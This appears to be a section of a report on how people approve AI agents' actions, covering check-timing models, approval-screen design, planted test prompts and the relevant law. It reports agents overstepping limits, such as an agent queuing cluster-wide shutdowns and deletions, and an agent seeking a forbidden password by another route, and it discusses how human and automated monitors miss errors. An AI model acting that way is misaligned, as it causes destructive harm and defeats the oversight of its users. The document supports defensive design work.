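Suppose an agent collects some invoices, copies the amounts into a spreadsheet and writes a summary. Each step is right 90 percent of the time, and an error in one step spoils the later ones. The person needs 10 seconds for each check and 3 seconds to inspect each step when looking for an error. The agent needs 10 seconds to redo a step. These numbers are invented. The expected time for the first run and for typing corrections is the same under either schedule, so the totals leave it out.

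With a check after every step, each step costs 10 seconds for the check. One time in ten, it costs another 13 seconds to inspect and redo the step, and then the whole process again, since the new attempt can also fail. If x is the expected time for one step,

x = 10 + 0.1 × (13 + x)

which gives 12.6 seconds, or 37.7 for all three steps.

With a single check at the end, all three steps are right 72.9 percent of the time and the person is done after 10 seconds. Otherwise, the time needed depends on which step has the first error.

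| First wrong step | Probability | Time to find it | Time to redo from there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting invoices | 10% | 3 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Copying amounts | 9% | 6 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Writing the summary | 8.1% | 9 seconds | 10 seconds |

After each repair, the person checks the end result again. If T₃, T₂ and T₁ are the expected times with three, two and one steps still unconfirmed, then

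T₃ = 10 + 0.1 × (33 + T₃) + 0.09 × (26 + T₂) + 0.081 × (19 + T₁)

T₁ is the 12.6 seconds already calculated, and the same method gives 16.5 seconds for T₂. The total is 21.9 seconds, so checking once at the end is much faster.

Now suppose that a check takes 5 seconds and the agent needs a minute to redo each step. Checking every step still takes 37.7 seconds, because the quicker checks happen to cancel out the slower repairs. Checking only at the end is now slower, at 48.5 seconds, because an error in the first step means three minutes of repeated work.

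A shortcut in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) leads to the same two answers. It puts the best number of steps between checks at about

√(cost of a check, measured in steps of work × average number of steps between errors)

In the example, the agent makes an error every ten steps. If a check takes as long as one step, the interval between checks is √10, or about three steps. If a check takes a twelfth as long as a step, the interval is 0.9 steps, which means checking every step. Because of the square root, the interval grows only tenfold when an agent makes errors a hundredth as often.

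### What the timing model leaves out

The model assumes that a person who checks a wrong result will notice the error. But in 5 of the 40 trials that Zhou and colleagues watched, people missed an error. Some of those cases were unclear, such as a hotel that cost slightly more but had better transport links.

Suppose the person in the three-step example notices only half of the wrong results and never rechecks a step they have accepted. About 15 percent of jobs would then end with an undetected error, whether the person checked once or three times. People might notice more errors when each check covers a single step. The choice between the schedules would have to take that into account, because on speed alone the best approach would be to accept everything unread.

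Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, includes missed errors by treating a check as a search. If finding an error takes κ seconds on average, the chance of finding it within V seconds is 1 − e^(−V/κ). With κ at 20 seconds, a five-second look would find 22 percent of errors and a full minute 95 percent. Someone trying to minimise total time, including the time lost to missed errors, should check only if

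share of actions that are wrong > κ / (extra time lost when an error is missed instead of caught)

With κ still at 20 seconds and one harmful action in 1,000, reading any prompt is worthwhile only if a missed action does more harm than a caught one by the equivalent of over five and a half hours of the user's time. Deleting a branch that colleagues have copies of would do much less harm than that, so a user can sensibly approve it without reading the prompt. Doing the same with an action that could lose a live database would be reckless, because the harm might be far greater.

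The calculation also depends on knowing how often the agent makes mistakes. In a small experiment, Lijo had a language model check drafts written by another model. When the instructions understated the drafts' error rate by a factor of ten, the checking model looked up 7 fewer of the 9 figures in each draft and let a wrong figure through in 22.5 percent of drafts, compared with none when it had the true rate. People may react less strongly, but overestimating an agent's accuracy should also lead them to check less and miss more errors.

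The timing model's most serious omission is irreversible harm. It measures an error by the time needed to find it, correct it and repeat the work. Zhou and colleagues leave financial loss, misdirected emails and permanently deleted files to future research, but they suggest compulsory checks for high-stakes actions, regardless of the agent's estimated accuracy.

Entering a huge redo time for such an action wouldn't solve the problem, because in this model the person checks a step only after it has run. Even if a check were scheduled immediately after `git push origin --delete old-login old-search`, the branches would already be gone from the server. At an approval prompt, the person has to judge the command without seeing its result.

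## Designing approval and editing screens

Designers have to choose a remedy for each kind of wrong approval, and some remedies have better evidence than others. The table shows the kind of support for each remedy. "Tested on agent approval" means researchers tried it on people judging agents' actions. "Tested in another field" means the evidence comes from places like hospitals and airports. "Argued by analogy" means the case rests on theory, incidents or users' opinions.

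| What goes wrong | Remedy | Support |
|---|---|---|
| A key meant for something else approves the action | No preselected Yes, a short delay before the prompt accepts keys, a separate key for risky actions | Argued by analogy |
| The prompt leaves out what matters | Show the effect, recipient, amount and any conflict with the request | Tested on agent approval |
| The person can't tell whether the action is final | Show reversibility | Argued by analogy |
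| The person approves from habit | Fewer prompts | Tested on agent approval, with no clear gain |
| The person approves from habit | Re-entry of a key detail, planted test prompts | Tested in another field |
| The person dismisses a warning about a gross error | Hard blocks | Argued by analogy with trading errors |
| An edit introduces an error | Stricter handling of malformed numbers | Tested in another field, by simulation |
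| An edit introduces an error | Units beside numbers, a second check of linked fields, a summary of changes | Argued by analogy |
| The person notices just after approving | A chance to take the answer back | Tested in another field |
| The person notices much later | Delayed sending, staged execution | Argued by analogy |

### Stray keys

If no answer is selected when a prompt opens, a stray Enter does no harm. Preselecting No is safer than preselecting Yes, but a stray Enter would then refuse work the user wanted.

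A short fixed delay like the one in Crush stops a single stray key, but someone typing 60 words a minute presses about five keys a second and may keep typing for much longer than the delay. It would be safer for the prompt to accept an answer only after half a second without a keypress, and to send anything typed before then to the message box. Over forty prompts, this would add about 20 seconds of waiting.

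Some Cursor users complained when Enter stopped approving commands, so removing the shortcut everywhere would be unpopular. A designer could keep Enter for routine actions and require a different key for deletions and payments. If a user approved thirty harmless commands and then pressed Enter on a deletion, nothing would happen, and they would have to look at the screen. Pressing the second key could also become a habit, but more slowly, because people would use it less often. That key should never do anything else, and the approve and reject options should stay in the same places.

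These changes are cheap, but by the earlier calculation they won't prevent many harmful approvals among people who barely read the prompts.

### What to put on the screen

In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people approved fewer harmful actions when the screen showed the user's original restriction and what the action would do. But people may not read everything on the screen. In the *Let the Agent Do It?* survey, 42 percent of respondents said they sometimes cut short or skipped the agent's displayed reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. When handling a permission request, 32 percent checked the named file and 25 percent focused on the command or title. The title is therefore a good place for the most important fact.

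For the deletion of old branches, the prompt could read:

> **Delete 2 branches from the server your team shares**
> old-login: Ana changed it yesterday
> old-search: no changes for 14 months
> You asked: "clean up old branches". You did not mention the shared server.
> Restore: possible for 30 days

The software should get Ana's name and the dates from the server, not from the agent's description, which may repeat the agent's misunderstanding. It can also check whether an amount, a date or a recipient exactly matches the user's request. If the request is vague, a model would have to judge whether the action fits, and it could misread the request the same way the agent did.

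The last line follows a recommendation in *Let the Agent Do It?* that prompts show whether and how someone can reverse an action. The researchers based it on what practitioners told them and didn't test it. A false assurance that the branches can be restored could do more harm than no answer, since it may make people less careful. If the software hasn't confirmed that a copy exists, the prompt should list recovery as unknown.

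Clear wording alone still leaves many bad approvals, as Yan's experiment with plain-language descriptions showed.

### When to ask, and when to refuse

A designer can reduce the number of prompts by sorting actions according to how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse them.

| | Easy to reverse | Hard to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| **Little harm** | Run it and keep a record, as with a change to a scratch file | Show it briefly before it runs, as with a routine email |
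| **Serious harm** | Save a copy, then ask, as with a change to a live website | Require re-entry or a second person, as with a large payment |

Software can't always sort actions correctly. For *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan had a model label tools by their consequences, such as spending or deleting. In a simulation where the user had banned one kind of action, the software failed to stop 14 percent of the tools that perform it and wrongly stopped 4 percent of the others. Sending uncertain cases to the user lowered the first rate to 11 percent and raised the second to 7 percent. The test set included ambiguous tools by design, so these rates may be worse than in ordinary use. Each label applies to a whole tool, so a payment tool gets the same label whether it spends $5 or $500,000. Limits on amounts therefore need a separate check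 of each tool call.

Software also shouldn't automatically turn repeated approvals into a standing rule. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that a run of approvals may come from fatigue or a deadline. It also recommends letting users distinguish between rejecting one action and rejecting an approach. For example, an agent told only not to open a password file could still look for the password elsewhere, so users should also be able to reject anything that needs the password.

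Hard blocks suit actions that nobody should approve without careful thought. In auto mode, Anthropic blocks sending code or secrets to outside destinations. A user who wants to proceed has to leave auto mode or run the command personally, and organisations can add their own limits. As Citigroup's order showed, a limit set far above normal use lets gross errors through, so someone has to review it regularly.

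People who approve agents' actions as their main job may also need limits on how long they work without a break. According to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, the EU lets airport screeners inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time, although researchers know little about how performance changes over a session. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre, describes a study in which detection began to fall after ten minutes when the workload was high, though at first by only 2 percent. Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks and rotation for people who oversee agents, but these would be hard to apply to a programmer who gets a prompt every few minutes while doing other work.

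### Edits that leave the rest of the form wrong

An amount field should show its currency beside the number, and a date field should spell out the month, because 10/3 can mean 10 March or 3 October. The software should also reject a number with two decimal points instead of guessing what the user meant. Thimbleby and Cairns's calculations support this change.

Since range checks miss most slips, the software should also compare a payment with the invoice, or with earlier payments to the same supplier.

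In the earlier hotel example, the user moved the arrival date by a day and forgot the departure date. After an edit like that, the software should check every field that depends on the changed one and show a summary before the final answer:

| Field | Before | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival | 9 March | **10 March** |
| Departure | 12 March | 12 March |
| Nights | 3 | **2, because the dates now cover two nights** |
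| Price | $540 | **$360** |
| Airport taxi | 9 March | 9 March, **before you arrive** |

The software shouldn't silently change the taxi booking, because the user may have booked it for someone else. It also can't detect that the user wanted to stay three nights. Showing the new total as a change makes the forgotten date easier to spot, whereas the old form still showed the three nights the user expected. Nobody appears to have measured how many editing errors such a summary would catch.

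### After the person presses Yes

Some people realise their error almost immediately, as in Fleck and Mitroff's search experiment. To let them cancel a mistaken approval, an agent could show an Undo button and wait ten seconds before carrying out an approved action.

A ten-second hold would not have helped the Citigroup trader, who took 14 minutes to notice the mistake. To catch mistakes like that, the software needs a longer hold and has to show the effect somewhere the person will look later. For a payment, it might send a message with the new account balance. The length of the hold has to depend on the action, since delaying a refund by an hour is harmless but delaying a bid may lose the auction.

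With staged execution, the software carries out part of an action and pauses before the rest. An agent with 400 customer emails to send could send five and wait for the user to check them. Spreading out the sales limited the damage from Citigroup's order in a similar way. For deletions, the first stage could be to hide the branches but keep them on the server for a month. Colleagues who need a branch would probably complain by then, and they know more about its value than the user who approved the deletion.

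An undo button may also make people less careful if they believe it covers everything, including messages that someone has already read.

### Redesigning a prompt for a large payment

Suppose a user asks an agent to "pay Moreno Builders' March invoice". The invoice is for $48,500, but the agent adds a zero. The original prompt shows this:

> Pay Moreno Builders for March
> `pay(payee=8841, amount=485000, ref="INV-2207")`
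> **Yes** / Yes, and don't ask again / No

The description is accurate but leaves out the amount. The command includes an amount but no currency, and 485000 could mean $485,000 or $4,850 because some payment systems count in cents. The screen also selects "Yes" by default.

The redesigned version has four steps:

1. **The user states the amount.** The screen shows the builder's name and the original invoice, with an empty box marked "US dollars". It doesn't show the agent's figure yet. Mitchell and colleagues recommend having people record their own view before they see an agent's, so that the agent's answer doesn't influence them. Here it also prevents the user from copying the agent's error into the box.
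2. **The software compares the figures.** The user types 48,500. The software displays "You entered $48,500. The agent proposed $485,000, ten times as much." It doesn't offer a way to pay until the user has resolved the difference.
3. **The user reviews the corrected payment.** The heading is "Pay Moreno Builders $48,500.00". Below it are the account's last four digits, whether the company has paid that account before, whether anyone has already paid invoice 2207, and the one field that changed. The answers are "Don't pay", "Hold, I need to check something" and "Pay", with none selected. There is no "don't ask again".
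4. **The bank waits 30 minutes.** The user gets a message with the amount and a link to cancel. The screen says that after this time, only the builder can return the money.

The next table checks this design against the errors described earlier.

| Error | What happens now | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stray Enter | Nothing, because no answer is selected | Little |
| Capture slip: the user means to refuse but follows the usual routine | Pressing the usual key isn't enough to pay | The user could still click Pay at the end |
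| Mode error: the user is thinking in another currency | The box and the heading both give the currency | The user may overlook it if the number matches |
| Description-similarity slip: the user answers the wrong prompt | The amounts will usually differ | Two invoices could be for the same amount |
| Wrong number in view: the user copies 2207 | The amounts don't match | Little |
| Lapse: the user forgets to ask the builder about a new account | "Hold" keeps the payment waiting until the user returns to it | The user may not press Hold |
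| Approval without reading | The user has to find the amount | The user may not look at the account |
| Mistake: the user thinks the work is finished | Nothing | The payment goes through |

The first step would also have exposed the Citigroup error. The trader would have typed $58 million as the basket's total value, and at the final confirmation the software could have compared that with about $196 billion and refused to continue. On the earlier screen, the software should have displayed "value unknown" when it had no price, and it should have shown one message about the total instead of a list of 711.

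Citibank might also have avoided its payment to Revlon's lenders if the software had asked staff to type the amount that should leave the account, because they could have done that without understanding its settings.

Each part of this design has some support, but nobody appears to have tested the whole sequence. Completing it would probably take a minute or more with the invoice open, which seems reasonable for a $48,500 payment but too long for a $12 subscription. If a company required it for every payment, people would start keeping the amounts ready to paste.

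### Planted test prompts

Airports have a well-established method, called threat image projection, for checking whether baggage screeners are paying attention. Software occasionally inserts a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the image of a passenger's bag. When screeners suspect a threat, they press a button, and the software immediately shows whether the threat was artificial. Screeners therefore see threats more often and get feedback, and the software records how many of the artificial threats they catch.

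*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 1.2 million such tests from 728 screeners at a European airport. Screeners' scores predicted how well they did in covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. An earlier study by Mitroff and colleagues found a modest correlation between the two in one set of data and none in another.

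The airport study had no comparison group without planted threats, so it doesn't show that planting them improves detection. Making threats less rare should help, but the airport planted them in only 2.9 percent of bags, and in Wolfe's search experiment, rarity still caused extra misses when targets appeared in 10 percent of searches.

A fair score for one person also takes a lot of tests. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 were enough for a reliability of 0.7, provided the tests weren't too easy. Reliability here is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people. They recommend at least 0.8 before a score has consequences for someone. Their formula for a test k times as long is

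new reliability = k × old reliability / (1 + (k − 1) × old reliability)

If 100 tests give a reliability of 0.7, reaching 0.8 takes about 171 tests and reaching 0.9 takes about 386. If 2.9 percent of an agent's prompts were planted tests, someone answering 50 prompts a day would need about 14 working weeks to complete 100 tests.

Planted prompts also have to be believable. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, found that the threat was oddly aligned with the other items in about one X-ray image in six, which made it easier to detect. The overall effect was small. They estimated that the airport's miss rate would have been 12.8 percent without these flaws, instead of 11.7 percent. A planted command could be harder to disguise, because a programmer fixing a login page would question a request to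 delete a payroll database.

Mitchell and colleagues support planting known errors and suggest giving people who miss them a break, a different task or retraining. They also warn that monitoring overseers is workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results to judge performance. Some airports already reward or penalise screeners based on their scores. Once scores have consequences, people may concentrate on recognising tests, or refuse anything unusual to protect their record.

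The tests could also damage trust in the agent, as Bainbridge feared for industrial plants, because a user who sees fake dangerous commands may overestimate how often the agent goes wrong. Telling users immediately after each test that it was a test, as airports do, should limit this. It would also keep users who have refused a real dangerous command from dismissing it as another test.

Planted test prompts suit a company that employs people to supervise agents and tells them about the tests. They are a poor fit for a consumer's shopping agent, since few people would tolerate invented purchases. Companies could also use planted prompts to compare screen designs instead of ranking people. They would show two designs to different groups, count how many planted prompts each group misses and discard the names. This needs only a few tests per person and gives managers much less information about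 individuals to misuse.

### Should people still approve routine actions?

Anthropic argues that asking developers to approve each command is an unreasonable burden, because they have to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day while trying to do something else. Its strongest evidence is the experiment in which the automated reviewer stopped far more of the planted dangerous commands than people did. It also reports that business users of auto mode submit about 25 percent more code changes, although teams that adopted it may already have been more productive.

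Anthropic describes harmful agent actions that the reviewer stopped while its own staff were using agents. In one case, an agent tried to shut down processes across about two thousand units of a computing cluster and had queued deletions that would have stopped training jobs on hundreds of chips. A person might have approved those commands during a long session. Anthropic selected these cases, so they show what the reviewer can catch but not how often it fails.

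In October, Anthropic announced it would make auto mode the default in most Claude apps on several plans, but the evidence in its August article covers only Claude Code. A reviewer that recognises destructive commands may be less able to tell whether a user wants to send an awkward email to a relative.

Wang and colleagues argue that some decisions depend on facts that the user never put in the request and that even a better model wouldn't have. They cite research in which agents that asked clarifying questions did up to 74 percent better on some tasks. They also argue that a direct rule, such as allowing an agent to read only one folder, is more reliable than having a model infer what the user would accept.

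In April 2026, they also cited the industry's reliance on human approval as evidence that it works better than the automated alternatives. That argument has weakened, because four months later Anthropic made automated review the default in one of the products they had studied. Companies may also have kept human approval because it was easy to build and left the responsibility with the user.

The argument about missing information is still sound, but it doesn't justify asking users about everything. Users know whether they want to pay a builder before the work is finished, but they may not know whether a long command will erase a disk. It makes sense to ask them about the payment and let software check the command.

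Mitchell and colleagues argue that poor human performance is not a reason to give up on oversight. In their view, companies have put people in a job that weakens the skills it requires, then given them little help. Besides breaks and better screens, they want overseers to practise the underlying work without AI. They also want employers to drop output targets that discourage careful review, and to choose overseers who don't benefit from an approval.

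Mitchell and colleagues argue that people's adaptation to search engines doesn't show they will adapt to overseeing agents, because a search engine returns results for someone to judge, while an agent takes actions that someone has to authorise. Better displays will not be enough either, because no display removes the fatigue of a long session or gives a reviewer expertise they lack. Mitchell and colleagues also say nobody has demonstrated that better-trained agents will make oversight unnecessary. They warn that training agents on tired people's approvals may teach the agents to write confident summaries that are easy to skim.

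They base their proposals on research in many fields but haven't tested them together on people approving agents' actions. Breaks alone could have only a limited effect, because Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even at the start of their sessions.

For routine coding commands, the evidence favours automated review, supported by a sandbox and hard blocks. The case for human review is stronger when decisions are rare and have serious consequences, such as the high-stakes production changes that Anthropic still advises people to review themselves. Those people will need the support Mitchell and colleagues describe, because they will have less practice once software handles the routine decisions. Claude Code also returns to manual approval after the automated reviewer blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, so users start getting prompts just when the agent has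 repeatedly proposed actions that were blocked as unsafe.

### What the law says about correctable errors

American law gives some protection to people who make an error while dealing with a company's automated system. Section 10 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law, covers errors. Every state except New York has adopted the act, as has the District of Columbia, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The Arizona Legislature's *44-7010. Effect of change or error* is one state's version of Section 10.

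Suppose someone ordering from a shop's website means to buy 100 tiles but types 1,000. The buyer can avoid the effect of the error if the shop's system gave them no chance to prevent or correct it. The buyer must also tell the shop promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and not have used or benefited from them. The rule protects individuals, not companies, and a contract can't remove it.

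Section 10 applies to errors made in dealing with another party's electronic agent. It probably doesn't help a buyer who carelessly approves 1,000 tiles proposed by the buyer's own AI agent, because that error arose between the buyer and the buyer's own software. The act also generally treats the actions of a person's electronic agent as that person's own. The buyer would have to rely on the shop's returns policy or the ordinary law of mistake.

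The rule encourages shops to add a confirmation screen, which the commentary on the act gives as an example of an opportunity to correct an error. The rule doesn't require evidence that people read the screen, so a shop could satisfy it with an "Are you sure?" box that catches few errors, unless a court decided that the box gave people no real opportunity to correct errors.

The EU's AI Act addresses oversight more directly but covers fewer systems. Article 14 applies to systems the law classes as high-risk, including some used in hiring and credit decisions. Most coding and shopping agents would fall outside it. The current text of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires companies to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, override or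 reverse its output, and stop it safely.

The article doesn't set a minimum catch rate or require approval prompts. A company could give its staff a stop button and a warning about over-reliance and still have reviewers who approve nearly everything. The article is more specific about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. With some exceptions for policing and border control, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Separate verification is important because nurses' required double checks were hardly ever independent.

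These requirements don't apply yet. An amending law postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the act (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028 (Council of the EU, amending text, 2026). Systems already on the market by the relevant date generally have to comply only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.
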